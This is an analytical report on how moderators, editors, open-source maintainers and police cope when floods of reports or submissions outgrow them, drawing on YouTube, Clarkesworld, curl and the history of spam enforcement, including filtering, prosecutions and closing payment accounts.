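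Amazon's million false alarms probably took little of the detectives' time. They came from one account and named no suspect or place, so there was nothing to investigate. A smaller number of convincing reports could do much more damage. If police can investigate about 200,000 cases a year and an attacker doubles the number of plausible reports, each genuine report is half as likely to be investigated, as in Kleiman's car park.

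Offenders would take a serious risk by creating such a flood themselves. To trigger a platform's reports, they would have to upload material that is or appears illegal, and each upload could lead police to them, as one Instagram conversation led police to Anderegg. The risk is much lower if police trace the uploads to someone else. Meta's reports about hacked accounts sent detectives to the wrong people, though nobody seems to have planned that.

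An attacker might be able to get police to ignore a platform's reports, including those about children in danger, without exceeding police capacity. Two-thirds of the specialist units stopped accepting tips from the country's largest sender after too many of the tips proved worthless. Police might do the same to another platform if an attacker made its reports look equally bad.

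## What do moderators do when the queue outgrows them?

Moderators who receive more cases than they can judge have four options: let software decide, stop accepting cases, make people wait, or take the most serious cases first. All four have kept services running, but the overload always harms someone, such as a user whose video is removed by mistake or an editor who has to read every suspicious story alone. Most senders of the floods described here seem to have wanted money or credit, and nobody appears to have planned them to exhaust the people handling the cases.

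### Letting software decide

In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers normally clear millions of software-flagged videos each quarter. With far fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only the videos they had time to check or let the software remove many that no reviewer had seen. It chose the second option, as it had briefly done after the Christchurch attack in 2019.

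| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and the appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Removals nearly doubled from the first quarter, which was a low starting point. YouTube removed about 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the increase over a year was only about 27%.

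YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, but the number removed by mistake was probably much higher, because more than 97% of removals were never appealed. In an ordinary quarter, reviewers would have cleared millions of flagged videos, but in this one many were removed without review. YouTube said it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

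The company also limited the harm from its mistakes. It mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. It assigned extra staff to appeals, and as reviewers returned, it sent them to the areas where they mattered most.

This is an imperfect experiment. The pandemic may have changed what people uploaded, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a June 2020 change in how the company counts appeals. Nobody knows how many harmful videos would have stayed up if YouTube had made the other choice, so the figures show the drawbacks of automation but not whether the benefits outweighed them. EFF, the digital-rights group, argued during the pandemic that human moderation is indispensable even though it doesn't scale, because software often misreads context.

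Software has improved a lot since then, but users still report mistakes of this kind. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* describes complaints in 2026 about the image-sharing site Pinterest, which was laying off 15% of its staff as part of a shift towards AI. Tiana Oreglia, an artist who collects reference pictures there, said the software kept removing pictures of women, even fully clothed ones. It flagged a painting of two clothed women embracing and removed a stock photo of a man with a gun as "self-harm". She won most of her appeals, but they took time away from her work.

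Other artists complained that Pinterest labelled their drawings "AI modified", including drawings more than ten years old. One artist had the label removed three times, after a day or two each time, but the software then put it on the next drawing. Pinterest replied that it uses both AI and human review, and that a person looks at each appeal and restores content removed by mistake.

These anecdotes can't show how often the software is wrong, since people rarely post about correct decisions. But the artist's repeated appeals point to a fault in the process. If a successful appeal corrects the decision on one picture but leaves the software unchanged, reviewers have to keep correcting the same mistake.

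### Closing the intake

On 20 February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023) that he had already received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. The magazine pays 12 cents a word, or $600 for a 5,000-word story (Willison, 2023). Other editors told Clarke that magazines with higher pay and no submission deadlines were getting the most machine-written stories, which he attributed to websites that promote writing as a way to make quick money.

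Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 and has coped with larger surges since. By 2024, about half of its 1,500 to 2,500 monthly submissions were AI-written, according to Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024). Clarke's *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans.

The order of reading changed. Software that Clarke wrote now checks each story and moves suspicious ones to a separate queue, which only he reads, while the magazine's other readers continue with the main queue. Clarke keeps the criteria secret and adjusts them regularly, because the patterns shift as they do in email spam. If he finds the software has misjudged a story, he returns it to the main queue and checks whether the filter needs changing. Some of these stories have been good enough to publish.

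Clarke says the filter is meant to relieve pressure, not to save time. It has added substantially to his own work, and dealing with AI has forced the magazine to postpone its special submission periods for stories in other languages. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time.

That rule may become harder on honest writers. Submissions rose by about 130 a month in 2025, and so did the number that Clarke suspected but could not prove were AI-assisted or machine-translated. He says none of them had a chance of reaching the second round anyway. A magazine can reject a doubtful story without giving a reason, but a platform that treated doubtful reports of abuse this way would turn away victims.

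The filter helps other magazines too. At Asimov's, at least 294 of the 1,149 stories submitted in December 2023 were AI-generated, and its editor credited Clarke's tools with helping to weed them out (Locus' *Year-in-Review* (2024)).

The second case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. The project began paying people for finding security flaws in 2019 and spent more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws before it stopped. More than 15% of reports used to be correct, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in whatever a chatbot told them about the code. One early report described a memory error in detail and proposed a fix, and Stenberg read the code three times before he began to suspect that the error did not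 exist.

He tried milder measures first. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports and moved them to another website.

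The number of reports soon fell substantially. Stenberg suspected that money had been attracting bad reports, but this can't be the whole explanation, because comparable open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase. The change of website may also have discouraged some people.

In March curl went back to its old reporting site, still without paying for reports, and the junk did not return. Instead, the project received a flood of good reports, nearly all written with AI. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) lists more than two dozen other projects with the same experience, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. At curl, the share of reports that identified confirmed flaws recovered to about 15%, and the number of reports doubled again. Ending payments probably helped reduce the junk, but AI models were also getting much better at finding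 flaws, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Good reports made the overload worse. If the number of reports doubles and the share that are correct triples, the project has about six times as many real flaws to handle. For each one, somebody has to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a detailed warning. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, and his wife became worried about his health.

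The curl project accepted no reports of security flaws in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The maintainers rested, reviewed improvements they had neglected and remembered why they enjoyed the work. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

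Stenberg had feared an avalanche of reports when the form reopened on 3 August. The first came after half an hour, but only seven arrived that week, and one of those described a real flaw, according to his email of 8 August 2026. That was no more than he received in a normal week in the spring. The number of reports was still "rather low" a week later. Many people who would have written in July had apparently not waited for the form to reopen, although other projects' security teams saw no slowdown that month.

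Some of the missing reports may have described real flaws, which would then have stayed open to attackers. The team was also lucky with the timing of the closure. On 15 September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, and the team confirmed it within hours. The form would have been closed if the researcher had tried to report the flaw about six weeks earlier.

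### Delay and ranking

By October the maintainers were overloaded again. They already graded flaws as low, medium, high or critical, and since 26 October they have kept only reports of high and critical flaws private. Anyone reporting a lesser flaw has to post the report on a public page, where anyone can help judge it (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Under this system, over 90% of the reports from recent years would have been public.

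Ranking suits curl because the maintainers can often judge severity from the report itself, and because people hardly ever understate what they have found. Senders often exaggerate, though, so the maintainers can't rely on their ratings. Ranking is harder for police working on child abuse reports, since a report of a single image can lead to a very serious case.

Publishing a report lets more people share the work of handling it but doesn't reduce that work, and it gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws. The maintainers also can't simply discard the least serious reports. Security flaws receive public reference numbers, and if curl refuses to number a real one, the reporter can appeal to the organisation that runs the catalogue. One such dispute, over a flaw that curl considered too far-fetched to count, took more than four months and three rounds of the same questions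 before curl won.

Sorting takes time in any field. *More Versus Better* (2026), a report on the academic journal Organization Science, says that editors reject many AI-assisted papers at the first screening, but that the burden on volunteers is still substantial.

Delay is the simplest response and works well when submissions or reports come in bursts. At Clarkesworld, authors whose stories look suspicious wait a few hours to a couple of weeks longer, depending on whether there is a surge, and Clarke can catch up on quieter days. But if reports keep arriving faster than people can judge them, the queue keeps growing.

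How much harm a delay does depends on the case. On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 reports at once from an Anthropic service that scans code for flaws. Stenberg spread them over several days to make the load easier to handle, and when he wrote *curl on OSS-Scanner*, eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed. This delay probably harmed nobody, because they were mostly problems that no user had ever run into. Leaving eleven intimate pictures online for the same time would harm the people in them.

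### Language models as moderators

A language model can read a complaint for far less than a person's wages. As an invented example, suppose a site receives 10,000 reports, a moderator costs $1.60 per decision and a model costs one cent. Moderators would cost $16,000 and the model $100. If 9,000 of the reports are easy and 1,000 are hard, and the model gets 2% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones wrong, it would make 180 mistakes on the easy reports and 200 on the hard ones.

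The site could let the model decide the easy cases and send the hard ones to people. That would cost $1,700 and avoid most of the 200 mistakes, provided the model can tell which cases are hard. But an attacker could raise the bill to $8,100 by rewriting 4,000 easy reports to look hard. The model can therefore handle crude floods, but moderators would still have to review a flood of ambiguous cases.

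The 45 reports about curl offer a small test of how a recent model handles hard cases. The scanner classified all 45 as security flaws. The maintainers agreed about five (11%), judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. In the remaining case, the model had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner therefore found a genuine problem in 41 of the 45 cases but greatly overestimated how many met the definition of a security flaw.

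A moderation model could fail in the same way, by correctly detecting nudity or an insult in a post but wrongly classifying the post as forbidden. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic built the scanner to find flaws rather than to judge other people's reports, and because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a flaw. A model with clear written rules and past decisions to follow might do better.

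Appeals could become the next bottleneck. YouTube received 325,000 appeals in the second quarter of 2020, which about 25 people could have handled at 200 decisions each per day. If AI tools had made appealing so easy that half of the affected uploaders did it, there would have been 5.7 million appeals, requiring about 440 people. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act would prohibit the company from leaving all of these to software.

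More appeals would do some good. Half of the appeals YouTube received that quarter were justified, and many people whose videos it wrongly removed probably never appealed. A chatbot that writes appeals would help these people as much as it helps spammers, and reviewers would have to read the appeals from both groups.

### Are institutions in an arms race?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think this back-and-forth will continue indefinitely. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), they argue that many institutions relied, without planning to, on writing being hard work. Newspapers, courts and journals could read everything they received because few people bothered to write. Now that AI does the writing, some institutions stop accepting submissions and others use AI to read them, so senders and institutions are improving the same technology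 for opposite purposes.

They do not expect the defenders to win, because capable models run on a laptop and nobody can withdraw them. They also doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human writing from machine writing, so they think magazines that want only human authors may eventually have to accept stories only from people the editors trust. They would still welcome much of the extra writing, because AI gives everybody the help that rich people have always been able to hire for a letter to a politician or a job application. They object to fraud, such as a lobbyist sending hundreds of letters in the names of different citizens, and want institutions to use AI in ways that limit it.

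Clarkesworld is evidence both for and against Schneier and Sanders. Its filter has kept submissions open for years, longer than a pessimist might have expected in 2023. The filter can make mistakes and still be useful because it only sorts stories into queues. But the number of stories that Clarke can't classify with confidence is growing, as Schneier and Sanders predict.

The idea of an arms race fits curl less well, because most of the people who flooded it with reports in 2026 wanted to make the program safer. They were often right, so even a perfect detector of AI writing would have led the maintainers to discard reports of real flaws. The project lacked people to do the repairs, and Stenberg's preferred remedy is for companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

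An institution can also avoid the race where software can test a submission directly. Proposed changes to curl's code have caused the project much less trouble than reports of flaws in it. About 200 automated checks run on each proposal, and nobody has to look at the proposal until it passes. The checks work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code, but no such test exists for whether a woman consented to the publication of a picture.

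## What worked against spam, and what did not?

Spam provides the longest record of what happens when sending a message costs almost nothing. Filtering helped email users most, while closing sellers' payment accounts did the most damage to the businesses behind the spam. Prosecutions were too few to make an obvious difference, and spammers who lost a host usually found another. Most of the studies date from 2003 to 2012, so their figures are dated, but the incentives they describe have changed much less.

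### Prosecuting spammers

Under the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email since January 2004, a company may send strangers unsolicited email until they opt out, as long as it identifies itself accurately, gives a physical address and provides a working way to opt out. The Act also created five federal crimes and let federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers sue. Krebs on Security (2017) quotes a critic, Balsam, who thought spammers would keep winning as long as enforcement was left to those few bodies.

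The Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) reports more than 50 cases in the law's first two years, 20 of them brought by the FTC. That is about one case every two weeks. By 2008, when one estimate put spam at over 120 billion messages a day, the same pace would have meant one case for every 1.7 trillion messages. This exaggerates the problem, because one case can stop a spammer who sends billions of messages. But each case was slow. The FTC listed three hurdles: finding the spammer, proving their legal responsibility, and collecting any money from them.

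The FTC thought the Act was working. It cited AOL, whose members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003, and the filtering company MX Logic, which found that spam's share of email had fallen to 67% in 2005. Both figures are weak evidence that the Act worked. Better filters could also explain the drop at AOL, and MX Logic itself saw no meaningful effect from the Act. It reported that spam volume grew in 2004 and that only 0.54% of spam complied with the Act that July, a share that rose to 7% in December (Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?*). Near the Act's third anniversary, the company was seeing more spam than ever (InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*).

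Honest companies changed their behaviour. FTC staff tested 100 large online shops and found that all offered a way to opt out and 89% respected it. A rule that mainly binds people who want to obey the law can still be useful, but it does little to reduce the large volume of spam that everyone else sends.

Academic studies are less favourable to the CAN SPAM Act than the FTC is. Kigerl (2010), in *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act*, found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam, and that compliance with one of the three requirements he examined fell after it passed. He later compared 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 with news reports of prosecutions, fines and detentions. The monthly totals published by LSE (2015) show no obvious change when the Act took effect, but spam does seem to respond to enforcement. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given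 prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, concludes that detention deterred spammers but fines did not, because many spammers could easily afford them.

Deterrence may be only part of the explanation. Detention could reduce spam even if it deterred nobody else, because a spammer in custody cannot send much, whereas one who has paid a fine can start again the next day.

### Filtering and sender authentication

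Email providers could not wait for the courts, so they filtered spam themselves. By 2005, some were refusing more than 80% of incoming messages on connection because the sending address belonged to a known source of spam. Software then scored the remaining messages and put doubtful ones in a junk folder. Recipients could still find messages there, so mistakes did less harm than if the messages had been deleted, and providers could filter more aggressively.

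Providers also restricted what their own customers could send. An estimated 60% to 80% of spam came through "zombies", home computers that spammers had infected and controlled without the owners' knowledge. One provider told the FTC that it had reduced spam from zombies on its network almost to zero by limiting how many messages each customer could send and stopping customers' computers from bypassing its mail server. But thousands of other providers had to do the same.

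*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) tested filters against Storm, a network of infected computers (a botnet) that sent spam on its operators' orders. The researchers added the addresses of their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Fewer than one in 10,000 messages reached an inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one in 760 of Storm's pharmacy advertisements. The study covered a few campaigns over a short period, and the researchers also found many small email services that seemed to have no effective defence.

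The filters still worked even though Storm varied the wording of each message, using templates and lists of interchangeable phrases. Novelty defeats hash-matching, but it was less of a problem here because filters can also check where a message comes from. Of the infected computers that reported back to Storm, 81% appeared on a single public blacklist. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half. Using AI to write better spam does not by itself give a spammer computers that are not blacklisted.

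Spammers attacked the blacklists too. In 2010 the Rustock botnet sent messages with links to meaningless web addresses in what researchers called a "blacklist-poisoning" campaign. The campaign produced 13.6 million of the 17.8 million distinct domain names in their data. Nobody could buy anything at an address that didn't exist, so this was a volume attack rather than ordinary spam. The researchers visited only a fifth of the domains, but that fifth accounted for 98% of the links they had received. Most of the domains they skipped were Rustock's.

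Blacklists are less useful if a spammer can pretend to be somebody else, which early email made very easy. Sender authentication standards make this harder. Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. A spammer can pass both tests with a newly bought domain, so authentication shows who is responsible for a message but not whether they are honest. However, it lets receivers assign a good or bad reputation to the right sender. The FTC recommended combining authentication with reputation in 2005, and Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since 2024.

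Spam filters protected inboxes but did not reduce the amount of spam sent. If a filter blocks nine in ten of a spammer's messages, the spammer can send ten times as many, and Kanich and colleagues write that filters did lead spammers to send more. Spam made up an estimated 70% of email in 2004 and 65% in 2017, according to Krebs on Security. The two figures come from different companies, but they suggest that providers were still receiving large amounts of spam long after most users had stopped seeing much of it.

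### What a spam message earned

To find out whether spam was profitable, Kanich and colleagues measured how many messages it took to make a sale. They did this by joining the Storm botnet, whose operators sent instructions through intermediate computers, called proxies, to the machines that mailed the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight computers they controlled, which became proxies, and changed the instructions passing through them so that the spam linked to the researchers' copy of Storm's online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but got an error message at the checkout before they could enter a name or card number. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

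| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

Storm therefore needed about 12.4 million messages for each sale. The 28 sales were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. The researchers estimated that they had seen 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. The pharmacy probably kept about half and paid the rest to the spammer as commission.

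Hiring somebody to send spam cost just under $80 per million messages at the time. A spammer who paid that rate would have spent more than $25,000 to earn a commission of about $1,400. The operators of the Storm botnet kept sending spam anyway, so the researchers suspected that the operators were advertising on their own behalf and paid little beyond the wages of a few programmers. If so, their margins may have been thin enough for a small additional cost to put them out of business.

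The campaign made only 28 sales, so chance could have moved the result by a third in either direction, and the researchers warned against applying their rate to other campaigns. But the revenue per message was so small that even a large error would not change the conclusion. A charge of $10 per million messages would have exceeded the campaign's entire revenue.

The same arithmetic limits what generative AI can do for this kind of spam. If a model costs ten cents per million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), a 300-token email would cost 0.003 cents, nearly four times what the average Storm message earned. To profit, a spammer would have to reuse each text many times or find far more buyers per message. AI is a better investment for fraud, where one victim may lose thousands of dollars, or for getting past a human gatekeeper.

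### Charging senders in computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed making each email take computing time to send. The sender's computer must solve a moderately hard puzzle before the recipient's computer will accept the message. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the date, so a spammer can't reuse an old solution. Checking the answer takes almost no time. The sender pays no money, and somebody who writes 20 emails a day would hardly notice the delay.

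If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a million messages would need about 2,800 hours of computing, which would cost $28 at one cent an hour. This is more than three times what Storm earned from a million messages, so a spammer who paid for computers would give up.

Spammers sent their messages from other people's computers. Storm's pharmacy campaign gave each infected machine in the study an average of about 11,000 messages to send over 26 days. Solving the puzzles for these would have taken each machine about 31 hours, and its owner would have paid for the electricity. A charity with 100,000 supporters and one computer would need more than 11 days to send a single newsletter.

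Laurie and Clayton made this objection in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004). They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spammers, whether they paid for computing or stole it, and compared the result with records from a large internet provider. Puzzles that hard would have stopped a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual volume of email. Email providers could exempt honest mailing lists, but somebody would have to decide which lists were honest, and spammers would also apply for exemptions.

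### Disconnecting hosts and removing websites

In November 2008, spam fell by around two-thirds almost overnight after two internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California. The journalist Brian Krebs had shown them evidence of what it hosted. McColo's customers included the operators of several large botnets, who used its servers to send orders to their infected machines. The machines were still infected after the disconnection, but many no longer received instructions on what to send.

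By March 2009, spam was back at its earlier level, according to Google's email-security business. The operators had found new hosts and regained control of old machines or infected others. Four months of reduced spam was still a good result from two companies' decisions. If spam had been running at 120 billion messages a day and recovered steadily, disconnecting McColo would have prevented nearly five trillion messages, though filters would have caught most of them. The case shows that cutting off a company many offenders depend on has a lasting effect only if they find that company hard to replace.

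Removing individual websites was slower, and the speed depended heavily on who wanted them gone. Moore and Clayton compared several kinds of site in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008). Phishing sites, which imitate a bank to steal passwords, typically disappeared within hours or a few days, because the banks paid specialist companies to find them and press the hosts to remove them. Sites that recruited people to launder the stolen money lasted nearly two weeks on average. These sites harmed the banks as a group, so each bank could leave the work to the others. Some online pharmacies stayed up for about two months, apparently because almost nobody was trying to remove them.

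Websites with child sexual abuse images lasted about a month on average, although such images are illegal almost everywhere and the penalties are far heavier than for phishing. Moore and Clayton blamed the way the work was divided. The Internet Watch Foundation contacted British hosts directly but passed reports about foreign sites to hotlines and police in those countries, who often had other priorities. These figures are for 2007, and procedures have changed since. But they give reason to worry about any removal law that relies on victims to make the requests, since few victims can pursue a host as persistently as a bank does.

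Even the banks wasted some of their effort. In a related study, Moore and Clayton found that competing removal companies did not share their lists of phishing sites. A site could stay up much longer because the company hired to remove it did not know about it, even though a competitor did.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

A seller can replace a website in minutes, but also needs a way to take customers' money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the message to the delivered parcel to find which services spammers would struggle to replace. Between August and October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion links from spam. They then visited the sites and grouped them by page design. More than a third of the links led to 45 sales programmes for drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software. These programmes ran the shops and paid spammers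 commission for bringing in customers.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a different card for each. Of these, 56 payments went through, and all but seven of those orders arrived. Through an arrangement with the card issuer, the researchers could see which bank had processed each payment for the seller.

One example shows how many companies a single sale could involve. An infected computer sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link relied on a Russian domain name, a directory server in China and a website hosted in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from Chennai, India.

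| What an enforcer could remove | How many there were | How easily a seller could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Links in spam messages | 365 million | By sending more spam |
| Domain names | 69,002 | For under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | On demand, from about $30 a month for virtual hosting |
| Banks handling over 95% of the advertised goods | 3 | In days or weeks, if another bank would accept the risk |

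The banks were a choke point, meaning a service that many offenders depend on and few firms provide. Sellers could easily move their sites to another internet address, although hosting had looked almost as concentrated, with 80% of the spam leading to sites at only 100 addresses. The 95% figure assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank, which repeated purchases supported with only two small exceptions.

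Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to sellers' banks on a blacklist, which investigators could update with a few test purchases. They expected political difficulties because it was unclear whether selling the goods was illegal where some of those banks were located, and spammers argued that Western governments were only protecting their own drug companies.

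### When the accounts were closed

Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and owners of well-known brands began making test purchases and complaining about the banks involved. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the effects using orders placed with 40 sales programmes over two years. After a complaint, the seller's account usually disappeared within 30 days.

Losing an account didn't usually put a programme out of business straight away. For 33 of the 48 accounts that had drawn complaints and then gone out of use, the programme took its next payment through a different bank. In ten cases (21%), the researchers could not buy anything again, compared with 18% for accounts without complaints, so complaints mainly forced sellers to move. The orders that sellers refused are hard to interpret, because some sellers had learned to recognise undercover shoppers.

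But moving was expensive. Banks that accept risky businesses commonly withhold 10% of revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller with sales of $1 million a month could therefore lose $600,000 with its account, and McCoy and colleagues report that losses could exceed $1 million. The complainant had spent only a few tens of dollars on a test purchase, far less than the seller could lose. This is the reverse of a flood of false reports, where each item costs the defender far more than the attacker.

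Sellers of pirated software suffered most. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products, and then about each new account they opened. Banks had no reason to accept a customer who would bring another complaint within weeks. A participant on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such programmes had closed, but at least two had survived by dropping that company's products and still selling other companies' software. They could do this because only the owner of a brand could complain about it.

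The pharmacies were more profitable and adapted better. Some disguised drug sales as cosmetics or groceries, and others replaced brand names with generic ones. Several began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away buyers. One spammer wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm", and another complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

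Closing accounts was still enforcement one case at a time. It succeeded because there were dozens of programmes to pursue instead of hundreds of millions of messages, and because the software company kept going after the first round. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that the method could also restrict services that knock websites offline for a fee.

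Cryptocurrency has probably weakened this choke point since then. McCoy and colleagues saw software sellers try Bitcoin and fail, but that was in 2012, when few customers knew how to use it. Somebody buying pills on impulse may still want to pay by card, but a determined buyer of illegal images is more likely to put up with the inconvenience of cryptocurrency.

### Removing the reward without removing the content

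Deezer, a music-streaming service, now applies a similar lesson by labeling fully AI-generated tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. It receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). They make up only 1% to 3% of streams. Many uploaders seem to want royalties rather than listeners. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent, usually because software played them to collect money.

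Like a junk folder, this approach lets Deezer act on every upload without deciding whether to remove it. A musician whose work is labelled by mistake loses listeners, but the track stays on the service. The low share of streams doesn't prove that the policy works, because most new tracks by unknown artists attract few listeners anyway. The uploads keep coming, as spam does, but users see few of them.

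Methods that remove the financial reward fail when the offender wants something other than money. The Christchurch video spread without anyone having to buy it, and users who asked Grok to undress women got what they wanted as soon as the picture appeared. Closing bank accounts does not stop people who trade child sexual abuse images for other images. People who file false complaints often want the removal itself, and a fee per complaint would also fall on victims.

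Some of the supply does depend on money. Subscription sites that generate abuse images have to collect payments, as do many apps that "nudify" photographs. MrDeepfakes, for example, closed when it lost one service provider. Cutting off such businesses would make abusive images harder to produce for people who cannot run a model at home.

The standard of success is also different. An email provider that stops 99.9% of spam has done well, because one more advertisement does little harm. But if a man sends a fake picture of his former partner to her employer, the harm is done once the employer sees it, even if the site hosting the picture kept it out of its recommendations.

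## Which rules can limit a flood before cases pile up?

Some rules act before anyone judges a case, by making prohibited images harder to produce or by making uploads and reports harder to send. Limits on senders stop careless people and lone attackers, but they also obstruct victims who have many pictures to report, and an attacker with enough accounts can get around them. Rules for the makers of image tools could prevent far more, because one change to a popular tool can stop millions of images. The broadest of these rules took effect only in December 2026, and no law can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

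### Limits on people who complain

The simplest limit is a cap on how many reports each account can send. Suppose the imaginary photo-sharing site from the first section allows 20 a day. The man who wants to bury his former partner's complaint under 5,000 false reports needs 250 accounts to do it in a day. But if he has posted 200 different pictures of her, she needs ten days to report them all.

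The table compares this cap with three other limits. The thresholds are invented, and the last column assumes that moderators wrongly reject one in 20 of her reports.

| Limit | Man with 5,000 false reports | Woman with 200 pictures to report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reports per account per day | Needs 250 accounts | Needs ten days |
| Identity check for each account | Needs helpers or other people's identities | Must send documents to the site that hosts the pictures |
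| $1 deposit per report, refunded if the report is correct | Loses up to $5,000 | Must find $200 and loses about $10 |
| Suspension after ten rejected reports | Needs 500 accounts | Risks suspension, since about ten of her reports fail |

The last limit puts her at risk only because the site counts rejected reports. If it measured the share rejected instead, her rate would be about 5% and his nearly 100%. The site could also raise the daily cap for people whose earlier reports were correct. An attacker could build a good record by reporting real spam, but that would take a few weeks and give the moderators some useful reports.

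Deposits seem to be the best option in theory. If moderation costs $1.60 per decision, keeping a $1.60 deposit for each false report would cover the cost of reviewing it. However, no large platform seems to charge a deposit for abuse reports, and asking victims for money would be hard to defend.

Europe's appeals system gives some idea of how an extra step affects appeals. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a user who loses a free appeal to the platform can go to an independent dispute body, which takes more effort and may involve a fee. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own figures for July to December 2025. The platforms reported 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. People with strong cases are probably more likely to persist,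 but the figures suggest that many others with good cases gave up or didn't know they could go further.

### How often do platforms suspend senders?

Under Article 23 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, platforms must warn people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" notices or appeals, and then stop processing what they send for a reasonable period. Platforms still have to assess each sender case by case, but one decision can cover thousands of notices.

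Platforms have rarely suspended anyone for false notices. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 67 such suspensions between January and June 2025. In the same period, Google received about 1.7 million notices of illegal content on YouTube, Maps and its other listed services, or roughly 25,000 for each suspension. Facebook suspended nobody for unfounded notices in those six months, according to Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025). Maynard counted 438 suspensions across all the largest platforms in the following half-year.

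The number is probably low because "manifestly" is a strict standard, not because so few people abuse the system. Of the 935,387 notices about Google Maps, 930,825 alleged defamation, and a moderator usually can't tell whether a restaurant review is false. Automattic reports that lawyers and private individuals now cite the DSA to demand the removal of allegedly defamatory posts, although such disputes often depend on whether a statement is opinion or fact.

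Automation may also hide abuse. Software alone processed about two-thirds of the 935,387 Maps notices, and Google took about 934,000 actions in response to the full set. One notice can lead to several actions, so these figures don't show what share of notices Google accepted. But a company that grants most requests will seldom conclude that a sender's requests are baseless.

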